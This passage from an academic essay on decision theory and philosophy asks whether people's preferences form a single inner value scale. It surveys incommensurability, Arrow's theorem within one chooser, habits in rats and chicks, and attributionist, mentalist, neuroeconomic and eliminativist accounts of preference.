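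Raz's example also doesn't rule out an inner scale, because a noisy scale could produce the same hesitation. Suppose a person rates both careers at about 50, but each rating varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. An improvement worth 1 point would raise the chance of choosing law only from 50% to about 53%, a change that would take thousands of choices to notice. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, suggests why a scale might be this noisy: representing values more precisely would make choices more consistent but use more of the brain's energy.

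### Two candidates for one job

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no universal scale of value even for everyday choices. In their main example, a university has to choose between two candidates for a job:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| h-index (based on how often others cite their work) | 62 | 40 |
| Teaching rating | 4/10 | 7/10 |

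Walasek and Brown call research and teaching "covering values", Chang's term for whatever a comparison is about. The selectors can easily pick the better researcher or the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown deny that any higher value, such as academic quality, would let a lead of 22 in h-index outweigh a lead of 3 in teaching. Trade-offs make sense only within one covering value. For example, an extraverted candidate who is slightly disorganised may still be the better teacher, because both traits affect teaching. When two covering values matter, the selectors have to decide by one of them or count how many each candidate leads on.

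Chang's own view, in *All Things Considered* (2004), is instead that a more comprehensive value usually makes it possible to judge which option is better overall, even when that value has no name. In her example, a philosophy department is choosing between two applicants for graduate study. Alyssa is more original and Bertrand writes slightly more clearly. Alyssa is better overall because originality and clarity are both parts of philosophical promise, and her lead in originality is larger than his in clarity. Research and teaching could likewise be parts of being a good professor.

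Chang's proposal is about what makes a judgement correct, and she says the strength of someone's preferences can't settle that. A comprehensive value could therefore exist without anyone computing it, so the dispute about what selectors do needs a different kind of evidence.

Their choice between these two candidates can't provide it. If they take Candidate 2, they may value each teaching point at more than 22/3 (about 7.3) points of h-index, or they may have looked only at teaching. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could keep the teaching gap at 3 and widen the gap in h-index. Selectors who care only about teaching will never switch to Candidate 1, while those who trade at a fixed rate will switch at some gap. If the teaching gap doubles, the h-index gap at which they switch will double too.

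Walasek and Brown cite two findings in support of their view. In the first, how much people would pay to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had been given. This counts against a fixed exchange rate between money and pain, but a single scale that adapts to the amounts on offer could produce the same result. In the second, people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, and could say they were unable to compare them. They said this almost 20% of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. So people seem to notice gaps in their judgements, and an experiment that forces them to choose will not detect those gaps.

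### Arrow's theorem in one person

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining the preferences of many people. Walasek and Brown apply it to a single chooser by treating each covering value as a voter. If the values share no unit, each can contribute only a ranking. In one of their examples, three values rank three apartments like this:

| Value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
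| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

Suppose someone compares apartments two at a time on location, size and rent, and takes the one that is better on more of the three. They take Apartment 1 over Apartment 2 for its location and size, Apartment 2 over Apartment 3 for its location and rent, and Apartment 3 over Apartment 1 for its rent and size. Their choices form a cycle, although their ranking of the apartments on each value is transitive.

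The woman who wakes up with a different ranking of drinks each morning also has majority choices that form a cycle, but the transitivity test that Yu and colleagues used can distinguish her from someone who counts values. She scores exactly 1 and passes. Someone who counts values makes the same choice every time, scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and fails. Experimenters have found few reliable cycles, but this is only weak evidence against counting, because three random rankings of three options produce a cycle in just 12 of 216 cases, or under 6%. A good test would use options chosen to produce a cycle.

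Other ways of combining rankings have problems too. With at least three options, Arrow proved that no rule can always produce a complete and transitive overall ranking while meeting these conditions:

- It works for any combination of separate rankings.
- If every value ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the values rank those two.
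- No single value always decides.

The third condition is close to the stability condition for an inner ordering, and adding up ranks violates it. In another of Walasek and Brown's examples, a person ranks three apartments on seven criteria and adds up each apartment's ranks. The totals are 13, 14 and 15, and the lowest is best, so the person prefers Apartment 1. If Apartment 2 is no longer available, the person has to renumber the ranks. Apartment 3 then totals 10 and Apartment 1 totals 11, so the person now prefers Apartment 3.

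A chooser with incommensurable values can avoid cycles and preference reversals by giving up the fourth condition, so Walasek and Brown go too far in concluding that these are inevitable. Someone who always decides by location, and looks at rent only to break ties, has a complete and transitive ranking, much like Ben with his cold drinks. A habit or a rule could fix the order of the values without comparing them, which answers Walasek and Brown's objection that the chooser has no higher value for deciding which to put first. A chooser can also avoid the problem if the separate rankings are similar enough, or if there is an exchange rate between the values. The theorem shows that someone with several separate rankings and no priority among them can't have a stable inner ordering of every possible set of options, though they may have one for most of the sets they meet.

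### Values that people refuse to trade

Someone who always chooses a home by location, and considers rent only when locations are equally good, gives location lexical priority. The term comes from the way dictionaries order words, using the second letter only when the first is the same. Such a person has an ordering but no exchange rate between location and rent, since no saving in rent can make up for a worse location. Sterelny's fixed hierarchies of drives have this form.

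Few people seem to act on strict priorities of this kind, even for very important things. If Ana gave her life lexical priority over coffee, she would never cross a road to get a cup, however small the risk. The psychologist Jonathan Baron made a similar point in 1988 about a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, who would accept without hesitation a treatment that raised her chance of miscarriage by only 0.00001. He took this to show that she can trade one risk against the other. Walasek and Brown reply that she could choose this way without weighing anything, for instance by ignoring differences too small to matter. An experimenter could test this by asking how much risk people would accept for infections of different severity. If they accept more risk when the infection is worse, they are probably weighing the two, because a fixed cut-off would not change with severity.

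Many people nevertheless say that they would never trade certain things. In "Protected Values" (1997), Baron and Mark Spranca studied people who said that no benefit could justify, for example, causing the extinction of a species. These people often thought a small violation was as bad as a large one, which would be strange if they were placing the harm on a scale. But when Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people in 2000 to think of cases where the benefits might be great enough, many gave up their absolute position. Many also accepted trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely enough.

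Refusals seem firmer in bitter political conflicts. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required the participants' side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among people who held it sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. These reactions were milder when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

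These people did not treat the value of a deal as the sum of its parts, since adding something good made it worse. But they could still have had a single ranking of deals. Raz's work on friendship and marriage suggests how. He imagines someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks refusing to exchange companionship for money is part of what it is to have that kind of relationship. If so, a month apart to look after a parent and a month apart for pay are different options, and someone can consistently accept the first and refuse the second. Adding money to the peace deals may likewise have changed them from concessions into sales, which people could consistently rank lower.

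People also refuse offers of real money. In a 2012 experiment by Gregory Berns and colleagues, people could earn up to 100 dollars by signing a statement that contradicted something they believed. While they considered statements that they later refused to sell, activity was higher in brain areas that other studies connect with rules and with right and wrong, but not in areas connected with reward. This suggests that they were following a rule rather than holding out for a very high price, though those brain areas have other functions too. People can therefore have an exchange rate for some of their values and a rule against exchanging others, and they may drop a rule when given a better argument or a different kind of offer.

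### Control systems that disagree

Animals also have several mechanisms that can each control what they do. Some responses are reflexive, or Pavlovian, such as moving towards signs of food. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger reported an experiment in which a food cup moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick ran towards it, and came closer when the chick ran away. The chicks had to run away to reach the food, but they mostly kept chasing it.

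Habits can also conflict with what an animal wants. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put the rats off the pellets by making them ill after they ate some. Rats with little training pressed less when they got the lever back, so they seem to have been pressing to get pellets. In one of Adams's experiments, rats with much more training kept pressing even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

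Both kinds of control can exist in the same rat. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine found in 2004 that rats with damage to one part of the striatum pressed less for devalued food even after long training. These rats could still act on the food's current value to them, but had lost the habit that would have hidden that ability. Such habits are harder to produce in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce them with extra training.

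Cushman (2013) finds a similar division in moral judgement, between a system that attaches value to actions and one that attaches value to their outcomes. Someone may hate pointing a toy gun at a friend and pulling the trigger, even though they know it is harmless.

Even two ways of learning about options may produce values that are hard to combine. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* gives the example of choosing between the latest film by a favourite director, which is judged from experience, and a highly rated film by someone unknown, which is judged from a description. In nine experiments published in 2023, Basile Garcia, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people choose between symbols whose value they had learned by trial and error and lotteries with stated odds. People largely neglected what they had learned, even when this cost them money.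 A single scale could fit this result by giving less weight to learned values, but it would then assign different numbers to options that are equally good for the person.

*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* concludes that conflicts between decision-making systems probably aren't settled in a single currency, although some of the systems may use one internally.

### Sripada's defence of one scale

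Some researchers still think one scale covers most choices. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, describes growing support for the idea that pleasantness and unpleasantness are the common currency of all intuitive decisions, in people and other animals. Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, offers a more general defence. He uses the efficiency argument for a scale and also answers the critics with three distinctions.

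He first separates currencies used at the moment of decision from those used during learning. He argues that even an actor–critic forms its tendencies in response to a reward signal, which has a size and can combine different kinds of reward, such as food and safety. He adds that, once formed, these tendencies also carry information about value, because they pick out the actions that bring the most reward.

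He is right about the reward signal, but it compares the results of past actions and does not rank the animal's current options. Natural selection also gave the giant sea slug its hormone by favouring slugs that left more offspring, but that doesn't mean the slug ranks its foods when it declines to eat its eggs. Unlike natural selection, the learner's reward signal is inside the animal, so it is a proximal currency for learning, but it doesn't meet the use condition for an inner ordering of the animal's current options.

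Learning may not need a single scale either. In simulations that Zack Dulberg and colleagues published in 2023, agents with a separate learning module for each bodily need kept those needs in better balance than agents that learned from one combined reward. The modular agents added up the modules' values to choose each action, so their choices still depended on a single scale.

Sripada's second distinction is between valuing options and valuing the systems that prompt us to choose them. Suppose a planning system assigns 12 to option A and 4 to option B, while a habit prompts the person to choose B without assigning values. We can't compare these outputs directly, but the person could estimate how well each system has served them and follow the better one. Say planning has brought in 9 units on average but takes time and effort worth 3, while the habit has brought in 7 and takes none. The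 habit is then worth 7 and planning only 6, so the person takes B.

There is some evidence that people do this. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people planned more when the rewards were larger, but only in a task where planning led to better choices. A rule of planning whenever the stakes are high would not explain this. But Hershberger's chicks are a counterexample. Chasing the cup never worked, so a chick that tracked how well its reflex worked should have stopped chasing.

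This kind of valuation also does not order the options. The person above takes B, although the only numbers attached to the options are higher for A. If planning became easier, so that 1 was deducted for its effort, it would be worth 8, and they would take A. A longer menu might make planning harder, so adding a third option could reverse the choice between A and B even though the person's valuation of both systems was sound.

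Sripada gives a similar answer about decision shortcuts, such as ruling out every apartment without a balcony. In experiments by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, people learned which shortcuts worked best for which problems, as they would if they valued each shortcut by its accuracy and the time it took. Sripada concedes that a person who then uses the shortcut doesn't choose among the options directly by their value. The concession is large because he also accepts that people use shortcuts very widely.

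Sripada's third distinction is the familiar one between utility that summarises preferences, as in economists' models, and value that generates them, as in mechanistic models. He calls the economists' models "axiomatic" in the published article and "representational" in the preprint, *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making and Intersystem Competition*. Walasek and Brown argue that a common currency would fix the trade-off between any two attributes, so that a new option could not change it. Sripada replies that this is true only of the economists' models, and points to mechanistic models in which attention wanders between attributes.

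This answers the objection, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If shifting attention can explain inconsistent choices, inconsistency is not evidence against a single scale, and support for one has to come from evidence about the process that produces choices. Shifting attention is also hard to distinguish from a switch between covering values. Walasek and Brown predict that context effects would disappear if an experimenter told people which value mattered, but Sripada could expect the same, because the instruction would also direct their attention.

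With these refinements, the view is that value influences nearly everything people do, through what they have learned, which system they follow and which shortcut they use. This is weaker than the claim many neuroscientists started with, that people value each option and choose the one they value most. Sripada regards the scope of the view as an open empirical question, to be settled one area of psychology at a time.

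### Local scales and temporary ones

A chooser could also have several scales, each covering some of the options. Walasek and Brown's covering values are like this, since each allows trade-offs within its own area. An animal can compare the energy in a distant fruit with the energy needed to reach it, without comparing either with the chance of finding a mate.

Money makes local scales harder to keep apart, because anything Ana spends on coffee is no longer available for the cinema. She could still avoid comparing the two by giving herself one budget for drinks and another for going out, a practice the economist Richard Thaler calls mental accounting. If the price of coffee rises, someone with a single scale may give up a film to keep drinking coffee, while someone with strictly separate budgets will drink less coffee and see just as many films.

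A person may also build a scale only when a choice requires it. The selectors might agree to count one teaching point as eight points of h-index for this appointment. Candidate 2's lead in teaching is then worth 24, more than Candidate 1's 22. That afternoon they have a common currency that ranks every candidate and settles whom they hire, even if they had no exchange rate in the morning and will use a different one next year.

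Individuals seem to do something similar without noticing. Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak reported in 2004 that people choosing between two jobs changed how they rated features such as the salary and the commute. As they approached a decision, they came to care more about what their preferred job offered and less about what it lacked. So part of the ranking that seemed to support their choice had formed while they were choosing.

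The scale can also start from an arbitrary number. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students in an experiment published in 2003 whether they would buy various products at a price given by the last two digits of their social security number, and then how much they would pay at most. Students with higher digits offered more, but nearly all of them offered more for the better of two wines. They seem to have had a ranking of the wines already and to have worked out its relation to money on the spot. (Later experimenters found much weaker effects of the arbitrary number.)

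A scale that someone builds for one choice may not last until the next, and this can leave them worse off. Suppose Raz's chooser takes up music, then swaps it for a slightly worse legal career than the one she turned down, and then swaps that for a slightly worse musical career than the one she left. If none of the legal careers is comparable with any of the musical ones, each swap may seem reasonable, but she ends up with a worse musical career than her first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang thinks people can prevent this by committing themselves to an option, which gives them a new reason to stay with it. A clarinettist who has done this will turn down a legal career whenever she is offered one. An observer could then correctly record that she ranks music above law, although she had no such ranking when she first chose.

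## Whether preferences are inner states, patterns of behaviour or neither

Whether the clarinettist already preferred music to law when she first chose music depends on what a preference is. Spurrett compares this question to an older argument about beliefs. Realists think beliefs are states inside people. Eliminativists think nothing inside people is enough like a belief to be called one. Attributionists think having a belief means behaving in a certain pattern, whatever produces the behaviour. People hold the same three positions about preferences, and some philosophers defend a fourth, that a preference is a disposition to choose that can have many causes.

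### Acting as if

Economists who care only about patterns of behaviour often cite Milton Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). Friedman imagined an expert billiards player whose shots we could predict very well by supposing that he judges every angle exactly and solves the equations of motion in his head. Nobody believes he does this, but the prediction works because a player who couldn't somehow get about the same results wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought economists could similarly treat firms as maximizing their expected returns, because firms that stray far from the most profitable course tend to go out of business, whatever their managers think about.

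On this reading, Ana's utility function predicts her drinks but need not resemble anything in her head. But Friedman's argument applies less well to her than to billiards players and firms. Bad players lose and bad firms close, so we expect the survivors to be close to the best. No similar process removes people who choose the wrong drink, so our only reason to expect Ana's choices to fit the ranking is that they have fitted so far. That doesn't tell us when they will stop. Someone who knew that she presses the leftmost lit button would expect the prediction to fail as soon as the office got a new machine.

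A follower of Friedman can reply that every theory has limits, and that economists find them by trying the theory out. That is a fair reply when trials are easy to run, but it is less help to a government that must judge, before deciding on an untried tax, whether the old pattern of choices will last.

### Mindless economics and its critics

Gul and Pesendorfer took a stricter view, arguing that economics and psychology address different questions and rely on different kinds of evidence. They held that economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so no discovery about the brain can refute them. A reviewer on Econlib (2006) grants that this is partly sensible, since nobody could disprove a theorem about prime numbers by studying cats, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating the two subjects by definition.

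As Noahpinion (2015) notes, they accept that economists draw inspiration from psychological insights and that experiments can challenge a model's assumptions about behaviour. But they object to rejecting a model directly on evidence from the brain.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec wanted to use such evidence directly, since they thought neuroscience was proving Jevons wrong about whether anyone could measure feelings.

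Suppose two economists want to know what Ana will do if the price of coffee doubles. One thinks she compares the drinks each morning and will switch to tea. The other thinks she buys coffee from habit and will keep buying it for a while. Both accounts fit her past choices, but recordings of her brain activity look more like habit. Camerer and his colleagues would count the recordings as evidence for the second account. Gul and Pesendorfer could say that the recordings helped economists think of a better model, which they would then test against her choices at the new price. If both sides can wait for those choices, they disagree about little more than the word "evidence", but if they have to set the price tomorrow, it is hard to see why they should ignore the recordings.

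*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because no general procedure for eliciting choices can capture all of its content.

### Real patterns

An attributionist can hold that preferences are real rather than useful fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern exists in data if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The description may include a list of exceptions.

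Suppose the machine offers Ana two of the three drinks on each of 60 mornings, and we know which two. Listing her choices takes 60 bits, one for each morning. Three drinks have six possible rankings, so 3 bits are enough to name one. If she goes against the ranking on three mornings, identifying those mornings takes 6 bits each, or 18 in all. Another 6 bits give the number of exceptions, so we can recover her whole record from 27 bits. By Dennett's standard, her ranking is a real pattern. With ten exceptions, this method would take 69 bits and save nothing, though a more efficient code could allow more exceptions and still be shorter than the list.

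Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, and disagree about which items are exceptions, with no deeper fact to settle who is right.

One worry is that patterns of this kind are too easy to find. A utility function summarises the average purchases of Becker's random shoppers, though none of them has the preferences it describes. Dennett could answer that this pattern is real but belongs to the crowd. He could treat Ana's habit similarly. If she presses the leftmost lit button, a ranking of drinks fits her choices only until someone moves the buttons, while the rule "press the leftmost lit button" fits them before and after. So the attributionist can use the same experiment as someone investigating the process, and describe the result as the discovery of a wider pattern.

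The philosopher and economist Don Ross used Dennett's idea to defend economics in *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005). For Ross, an economic agent is anything whose behaviour fits a utility function well enough for long enough. An insect's behaviour may fit one for its whole life. A person's tastes change, so one person may amount to several agents in succession. People are as consistent as they are partly because others hold them to their commitments. Ross also thinks that economists and psychologists mean different things by "choice". Economists study how behaviour responds to incentives, usually across a population, rather than what happens in one person's head on one occasion. If he is right, economists don't need to assume inner orderings, though people may still have them.

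Spurrett treats Dennett as the model of an attributionist, but Dennett also has views about the processes behind choice. In *Comment on Spurrett* (2018), Dennett agrees that an animal has to set priorities among the things it can do. He thinks a brain needs a "functional bottleneck" where possible actions compete, though the bottleneck is probably not in any one place. He would rather not argue about whether this competition represents preferences in a common currency. But he thinks an animal needs a representation to notice that its preferences are competing, and he leaves open whether any animals notice this.

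He also wonders what would follow if we took the word "currency" literally. Neurons would then need something to buy with it, perhaps more branches, which would bring them more connections and influence.

Dennett's bottleneck does not amount to an inner ordering, since a competition can have a winner without anything ranking the contestants by value. Experimenters can investigate whether each contestant's strength carries information about its value, as Ballesta and colleagues did by passing currents through monkeys' brains. Since evidence could help with this part of the argument, it seems a pity to avoid it.

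### Choices and beliefs

Hausman's point that people can base choices on false beliefs is also an argument against identifying preferences with choices. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. An economist who said he preferred death would wrongly predict what he would do if he knew she was alive.

Hausman defines a preference as a comparison of options that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. On this view, if Ana craves coffee but judges that her promise to her doctor matters more, she prefers tea to coffee.

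Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about beliefs but thinks the theory survives it. In one of her examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. Economists can avoid attributing a taste for wasabi to Sam if they describe the options properly. Her rule has two parts:

- The description must fit what the person believes about the options.
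- It must include any feature the person notices that would change their choice.

Economists who follow this rule need to know some of Sam's beliefs, but they can stay silent about what motivates Sam.

Beck (2024) replies in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the second part brings motives back under another name. Suppose an important meeting affects what Ana drinks and the colour of the cup doesn't. Thoma's rule includes the meeting in the description and leaves out the colour. The obvious explanation is that Ana cares about the meeting and not the colour. Thoma could answer that an economist can find out which features matter by varying them and watching what Ana does, without knowing why they matter. That seems right as a method, but Beck also asks for an explanation, and watching more choices doesn't provide one.

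Thoma's *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (2021) describes someone who drinks coffee on a quiet day because they like the taste, and tea on the day of a meeting because coffee makes them nervous. To fit both choices to one ranking, an economist has to rank options like "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". But on the quiet day the person just wanted coffee and wasn't thinking about meetings. The finely divided preferences in the economist's model don't match any state the person was in, so Thoma thinks we should read them as descriptions of behaviour.

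Beck suggests that the preference could be the whole mechanism that produces coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if only part of it is active on a given day. Attributing this mechanism to someone is informative because it rules out mechanisms that would produce coffee every day. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this kind of account a program explanation. For example, if a sealed flask of boiling water cracks, some particular molecule broke the glass, but we explain the crack by the heat, which made it almost certain that some molecule would.

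This is a good defence of the claim that preferences are inner states, but it doesn't show that they form an inner ordering. The mechanism could be a rule such as "coffee, unless there is a meeting", which contains no ranking of the drinks.

### Can a pattern explain a choice?

If "Ana prefers coffee" only means that she chooses it, then "she chose coffee because she prefers it" means that she chose coffee because she chooses it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong idea of explanation. On the account she favours, scientists explain facts by deriving many of them from a few principles. Ana's ranking explains her 60 choices because we can derive nearly all of them from it.

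This avoids the circle, but it makes explanation rather too easy. If Ana presses the leftmost lit button, her ranking unifies the record just as well, yet most people would say that the buttons' positions explain what she drank. Vredenburgh could reply that the button rule unifies more once we add choices from other machines. But we would want to say that the buttons' positions explained her choices even if she never used another machine.

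Other defenders rely on a popular theory of causation, according to which one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. They hope to show that a pattern of choices can cause further choices. Beck doubts it. For example, Ana takes coffee over tea, and a lottery ticket for coffee over a ticket for tea. If a colleague jogged her arm so that she pressed the tea button, she would still take the coffee ticket afterwards. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever in Ana produced them, and that is what realists mean by her preference.

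The philosopher Christopher Clarke holds that someone prefers X to Y if they would choose X in certain circumstances, and a defender of this behaviourist view can count beliefs among the circumstances. An example from the philosopher Francesco Guala challenges the view. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and regrets that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can say that Tony would give if he expected others to, while Vince wouldn't. Beck objects that we can already infer this from Tony's regret, before anyone has changed their behaviour, and that the behaviourist has no simple explanation of why we can. A realist can explain it by saying that the same state in Tony produces both his regret and his readiness to give.

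### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List defend realism about preferences and beliefs, which they call mentalism. They think these states are as real as electrons and electromagnetic fields, which nobody observes directly either. Physicists accept electrons because their best theories need them, and Dietrich and List think social scientists should treat preferences the same way.

Physicists trust that electrons exist partly because very different experiments give consistent results about them. If Ana has an inner preference for coffee, it should similarly show up in what she chooses, what she would pay, what she says, and how disappointed she is when the machine runs out. Many of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers fail this test, because they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. A mentalist can answer that prices measure preferences poorly, just as a thermometer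 in the sun measures air temperature poorly. That would be convincing if we could predict which measures will be wrong and in which direction. We can partly do this for prices, because people tend to overprice bets with large prizes.

### Preferences as firing rates

Glimcher goes further than Dietrich and List, who don't want brain processes to replace states of mind. In *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2011), he separates "soft" theories, on which people choose as if they were maximizing something, from "hard" theories, on which the brain computes the quantity that the theory describes. He defends a hard theory, in which the value of an option is an average rate of firing in certain neurons. This rate, measured in spikes per second, has a natural zero and unit, which economists' utilities lack. A hard theory that predicted every choice would still be false if neuroscientists looked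 in the right places and found no such quantity, whereas that finding wouldn't refute a soft theory.

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli criticised this programme in "The Futile Search for True Utility" (2013). Economists already had decision utility, which they infer from choices, and experienced utility, which is how good something feels. According to *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca 2022), Fumagalli objects that neural utility gives economists more leeway without pinning down the other two.

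Suppose we place tea on a scale from juice at 0 to coffee at 1, and get 0.75 from Ana's choices, 0.6 from her reports of pleasure and 0.8 from the firing rate of her neurons. The neural figure isn't the true one just because it came from her brain. Researchers first called the firing rate "value" because it correlated with choices, so they need some further reason to trust the firing rate over the choices when the two differ.

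Glimcher does have a further reason to use the firing rates, at least for understanding how Ana chooses. If they cause her choices, including her inconsistent ones, we can learn more from them than from her reports of pleasure, and they would be a good candidate for her inner ordering. But he would have shown only that the firing rates determine her choices. He would need a different argument to show that they measure how much the drinks are really worth to her.

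### Goods or actions

Some neuroscientists have also hoped to use the brain to define economic choice. Because value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex mostly don't depend on which movement a monkey has to make, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that economic choice is "essentially choice between goods rather than choice between actions". Glimcher's earlier model assigned values to actions. He and Michael Platt had found neurons in the parietal cortex that responded to the size and probability of the reward for a particular eye movement.

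Petracca objects that a definition in terms of goods would divide choices in a strange way. A customer might choose between a Nebbiolo and a Negramaro from a wine list, or by picking up the two bottles and reading the labels. If the second choice involved value signals that depended on movement, it wouldn't count as economic, although the customer would be buying the same wine at the same price. Petracca also suspects that the definition confirms itself, because its defenders start from the intuition that ordering from a menu is a typical economic choice, design experiments that resemble menus, and then find the kind of signal that menus produce.

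Padoa-Schioppa can reply that sciences often redraw everyday categories, and he has some evidence that goes beyond the simplest choices. He and Xinying Cai varied how far monkeys had to move their eyes to get each juice, and found that the monkeys still seemed to compare juices, not movements. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa acknowledged that the choice and the movement often can't be separated outside the laboratory. A new category also has to be useful, and this one would make economists leave out purchases that their theories already handle.

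The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has proposed a model in which goods compete with one another while actions do the same, and the two competitions influence each other until they agree. A desirable option that takes a lot of effort might lead among the goods but trail among the actions. If Cisek is right, a ranking of goods found in one part of the brain may not settle the choice by itself. Dennett welcomed an earlier version of Cisek's idea as a more detailed account of the competition Dennett had in mind.

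### No preferences inside

Eliminativists think there is no ranking to find. Brooks's robots showed that a machine can act sensibly without one, and the philosopher Andy Clark, whom Brooks influenced, argues that much of the order in people's economic choices comes from the institutions around them. The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). In a passage included in the lecture slides *dual process theory contra decision theory*, he says that no method could uncover our inner motives and preferences, "because they don't exist", and he thinks we make them up as we go.

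Chater draws on experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. In 2005 they showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice. People missed about three quarters of the swaps and explained what they liked about a face they had just turned down. In a later experiment, people who saw the pairs again tended to choose the face they wrongly believed they had chosen the first time.

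These results are stronger evidence against relying on people's explanations of their choices than against inner orderings. The faces in a pair were often about equally attractive, and the choice had no consequences for participants. Someone who missed this swap might still object at once if a colleague replaced their coffee with juice. An eliminativist also has to explain why most people choose fairly consistently across dozens of budgets.

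Chater answers that people improvise but follow their own precedents. Ana takes coffee today because she took it yesterday, and she doesn't need a ranking to do so. If following a precedent means remembering the earlier choice, this explanation doesn't always hold. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues had people with amnesia rank art prints, choose between pairs of them, and rank them again. Like people with normal memories, the participants with amnesia moved the prints they had chosen up and the ones they had rejected down, although they had little or no memory of choosing. Their choices had caused a lasting change in them that affected the later ranking. Chater could call this change a precedent, but it looks a good deal like a preference.

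*dual process theory contra decision theory* suggests a milder conclusion. If separate processes control what an animal does, its behaviour as a whole may break the axioms of decision theory, and we then can't use the theory to work out what the animal wants. Adams's rats kept pressing a lever for pellets they would no longer eat. One process in the rat seems to favour the pellets and another to reject them, and each could contain an ordering even if the rat as a whole has none.

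### Dispositions with many bases

Guala thinks preferences are dispositions, rather than regularities in behaviour or mental states. On his account, they depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases. A wine glass and a biscuit are both fragile, but for different physical reasons. Likewise, a shopper may prefer the cheaper of two suppliers because of how she feels about money, and a company may do so because of its purchasing rules. This would explain why economists can apply one theory to shoppers, households and companies, and why they are reluctant to say what a preference is made of.

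The reference to beliefs rules out some apparent preferences. If Ana always presses the leftmost button and gets coffee, her record suggests that she prefers coffee. But if she would press the same button even after being told that the coffee had moved, she doesn't prefer coffee in the sense that matters.

A critic may object that dispositions explain very little, as with the doctor Molière mocked for saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Guala could reply, as Beck does, that naming the disposition rules out some causes. If Ana has the disposition, we know that neither the machine's layout nor a jogged elbow explains why she got coffee. We still don't know whether she ranks the drinks, follows a checklist or has learned a separate response to each menu, since any of these can be the basis of the same disposition.

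The views differ in which link they accept between a revealed ordering and something inside the chooser, whether agreement, causation or identity, and in what would count against them:

| View | Link it accepts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributionism | None is needed, though an inner ranking may happen to agree | Facts about the process regularly predict new choices that the known pattern gets wrong |
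| Mentalism | Causation, by states of mind | Changing what people want or believe leaves their choices as they were |
| Glimcher's hard theory | Causation, by firing rates that are identical with value | Changing those firing rates leaves choices as they were |
| Eliminativism | None | A ranking measured in advance predicts choices between new pairs, and changing it changes them |
| Dispositions | At most identity in the single case, between a disposition and its basis | The choices we explain by preferences turn out not to respond to beliefs |

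Evidence can count only indirectly against an attributionist who is stipulating how economists should use the word "preference". It may show that this usage does not help much with prediction.

### Mistaken choices

These disagreements matter in practice when a government wants to protect people from their own choices. For Gul and Pesendorfer, an economist who says that Ana is better off with coffee means only that she would choose it, so the economist cannot also say that some choices make people worse off by their own standards. Many economists want to be able to say this. A smoker who is trying to quit may see a lighter and reach for a cigarette, and it seems natural to call this a mistake. Some economists hope that brain recordings could help distinguish such mistakes from what people really prefer.

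In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) compares two accounts of smoking. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addicts take future harm into account and follow a consistent plan. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2004 that cues such as the sight of a lighter can trigger choices that go against a person's interests. According to Zhu, both accounts can predict the same start to smoking, response to an expected price rise, and stated wish to stop.

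Two people who both choose to smoke might still differ in their brain activity. Suppose each gets a reward of 5 from a cigarette. The first follows a plan and expected 5, so the difference between the reward and the expectation is 0. A cue had inflated the second smoker's expectation to 9, so the difference is −4. Dopamine neurons seem to signal this difference, so they should respond less in the second smoker.

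Zhu proves a general version of this. Under certain assumptions, neural data can separate two models that fit the same choices exactly when the models imply different signals for those choices. One assumption is that researchers decide in advance which kinds of link they will allow between the hidden quantity and the signal. Otherwise, a defender of either model could adjust the link until the model fitted the neural data.

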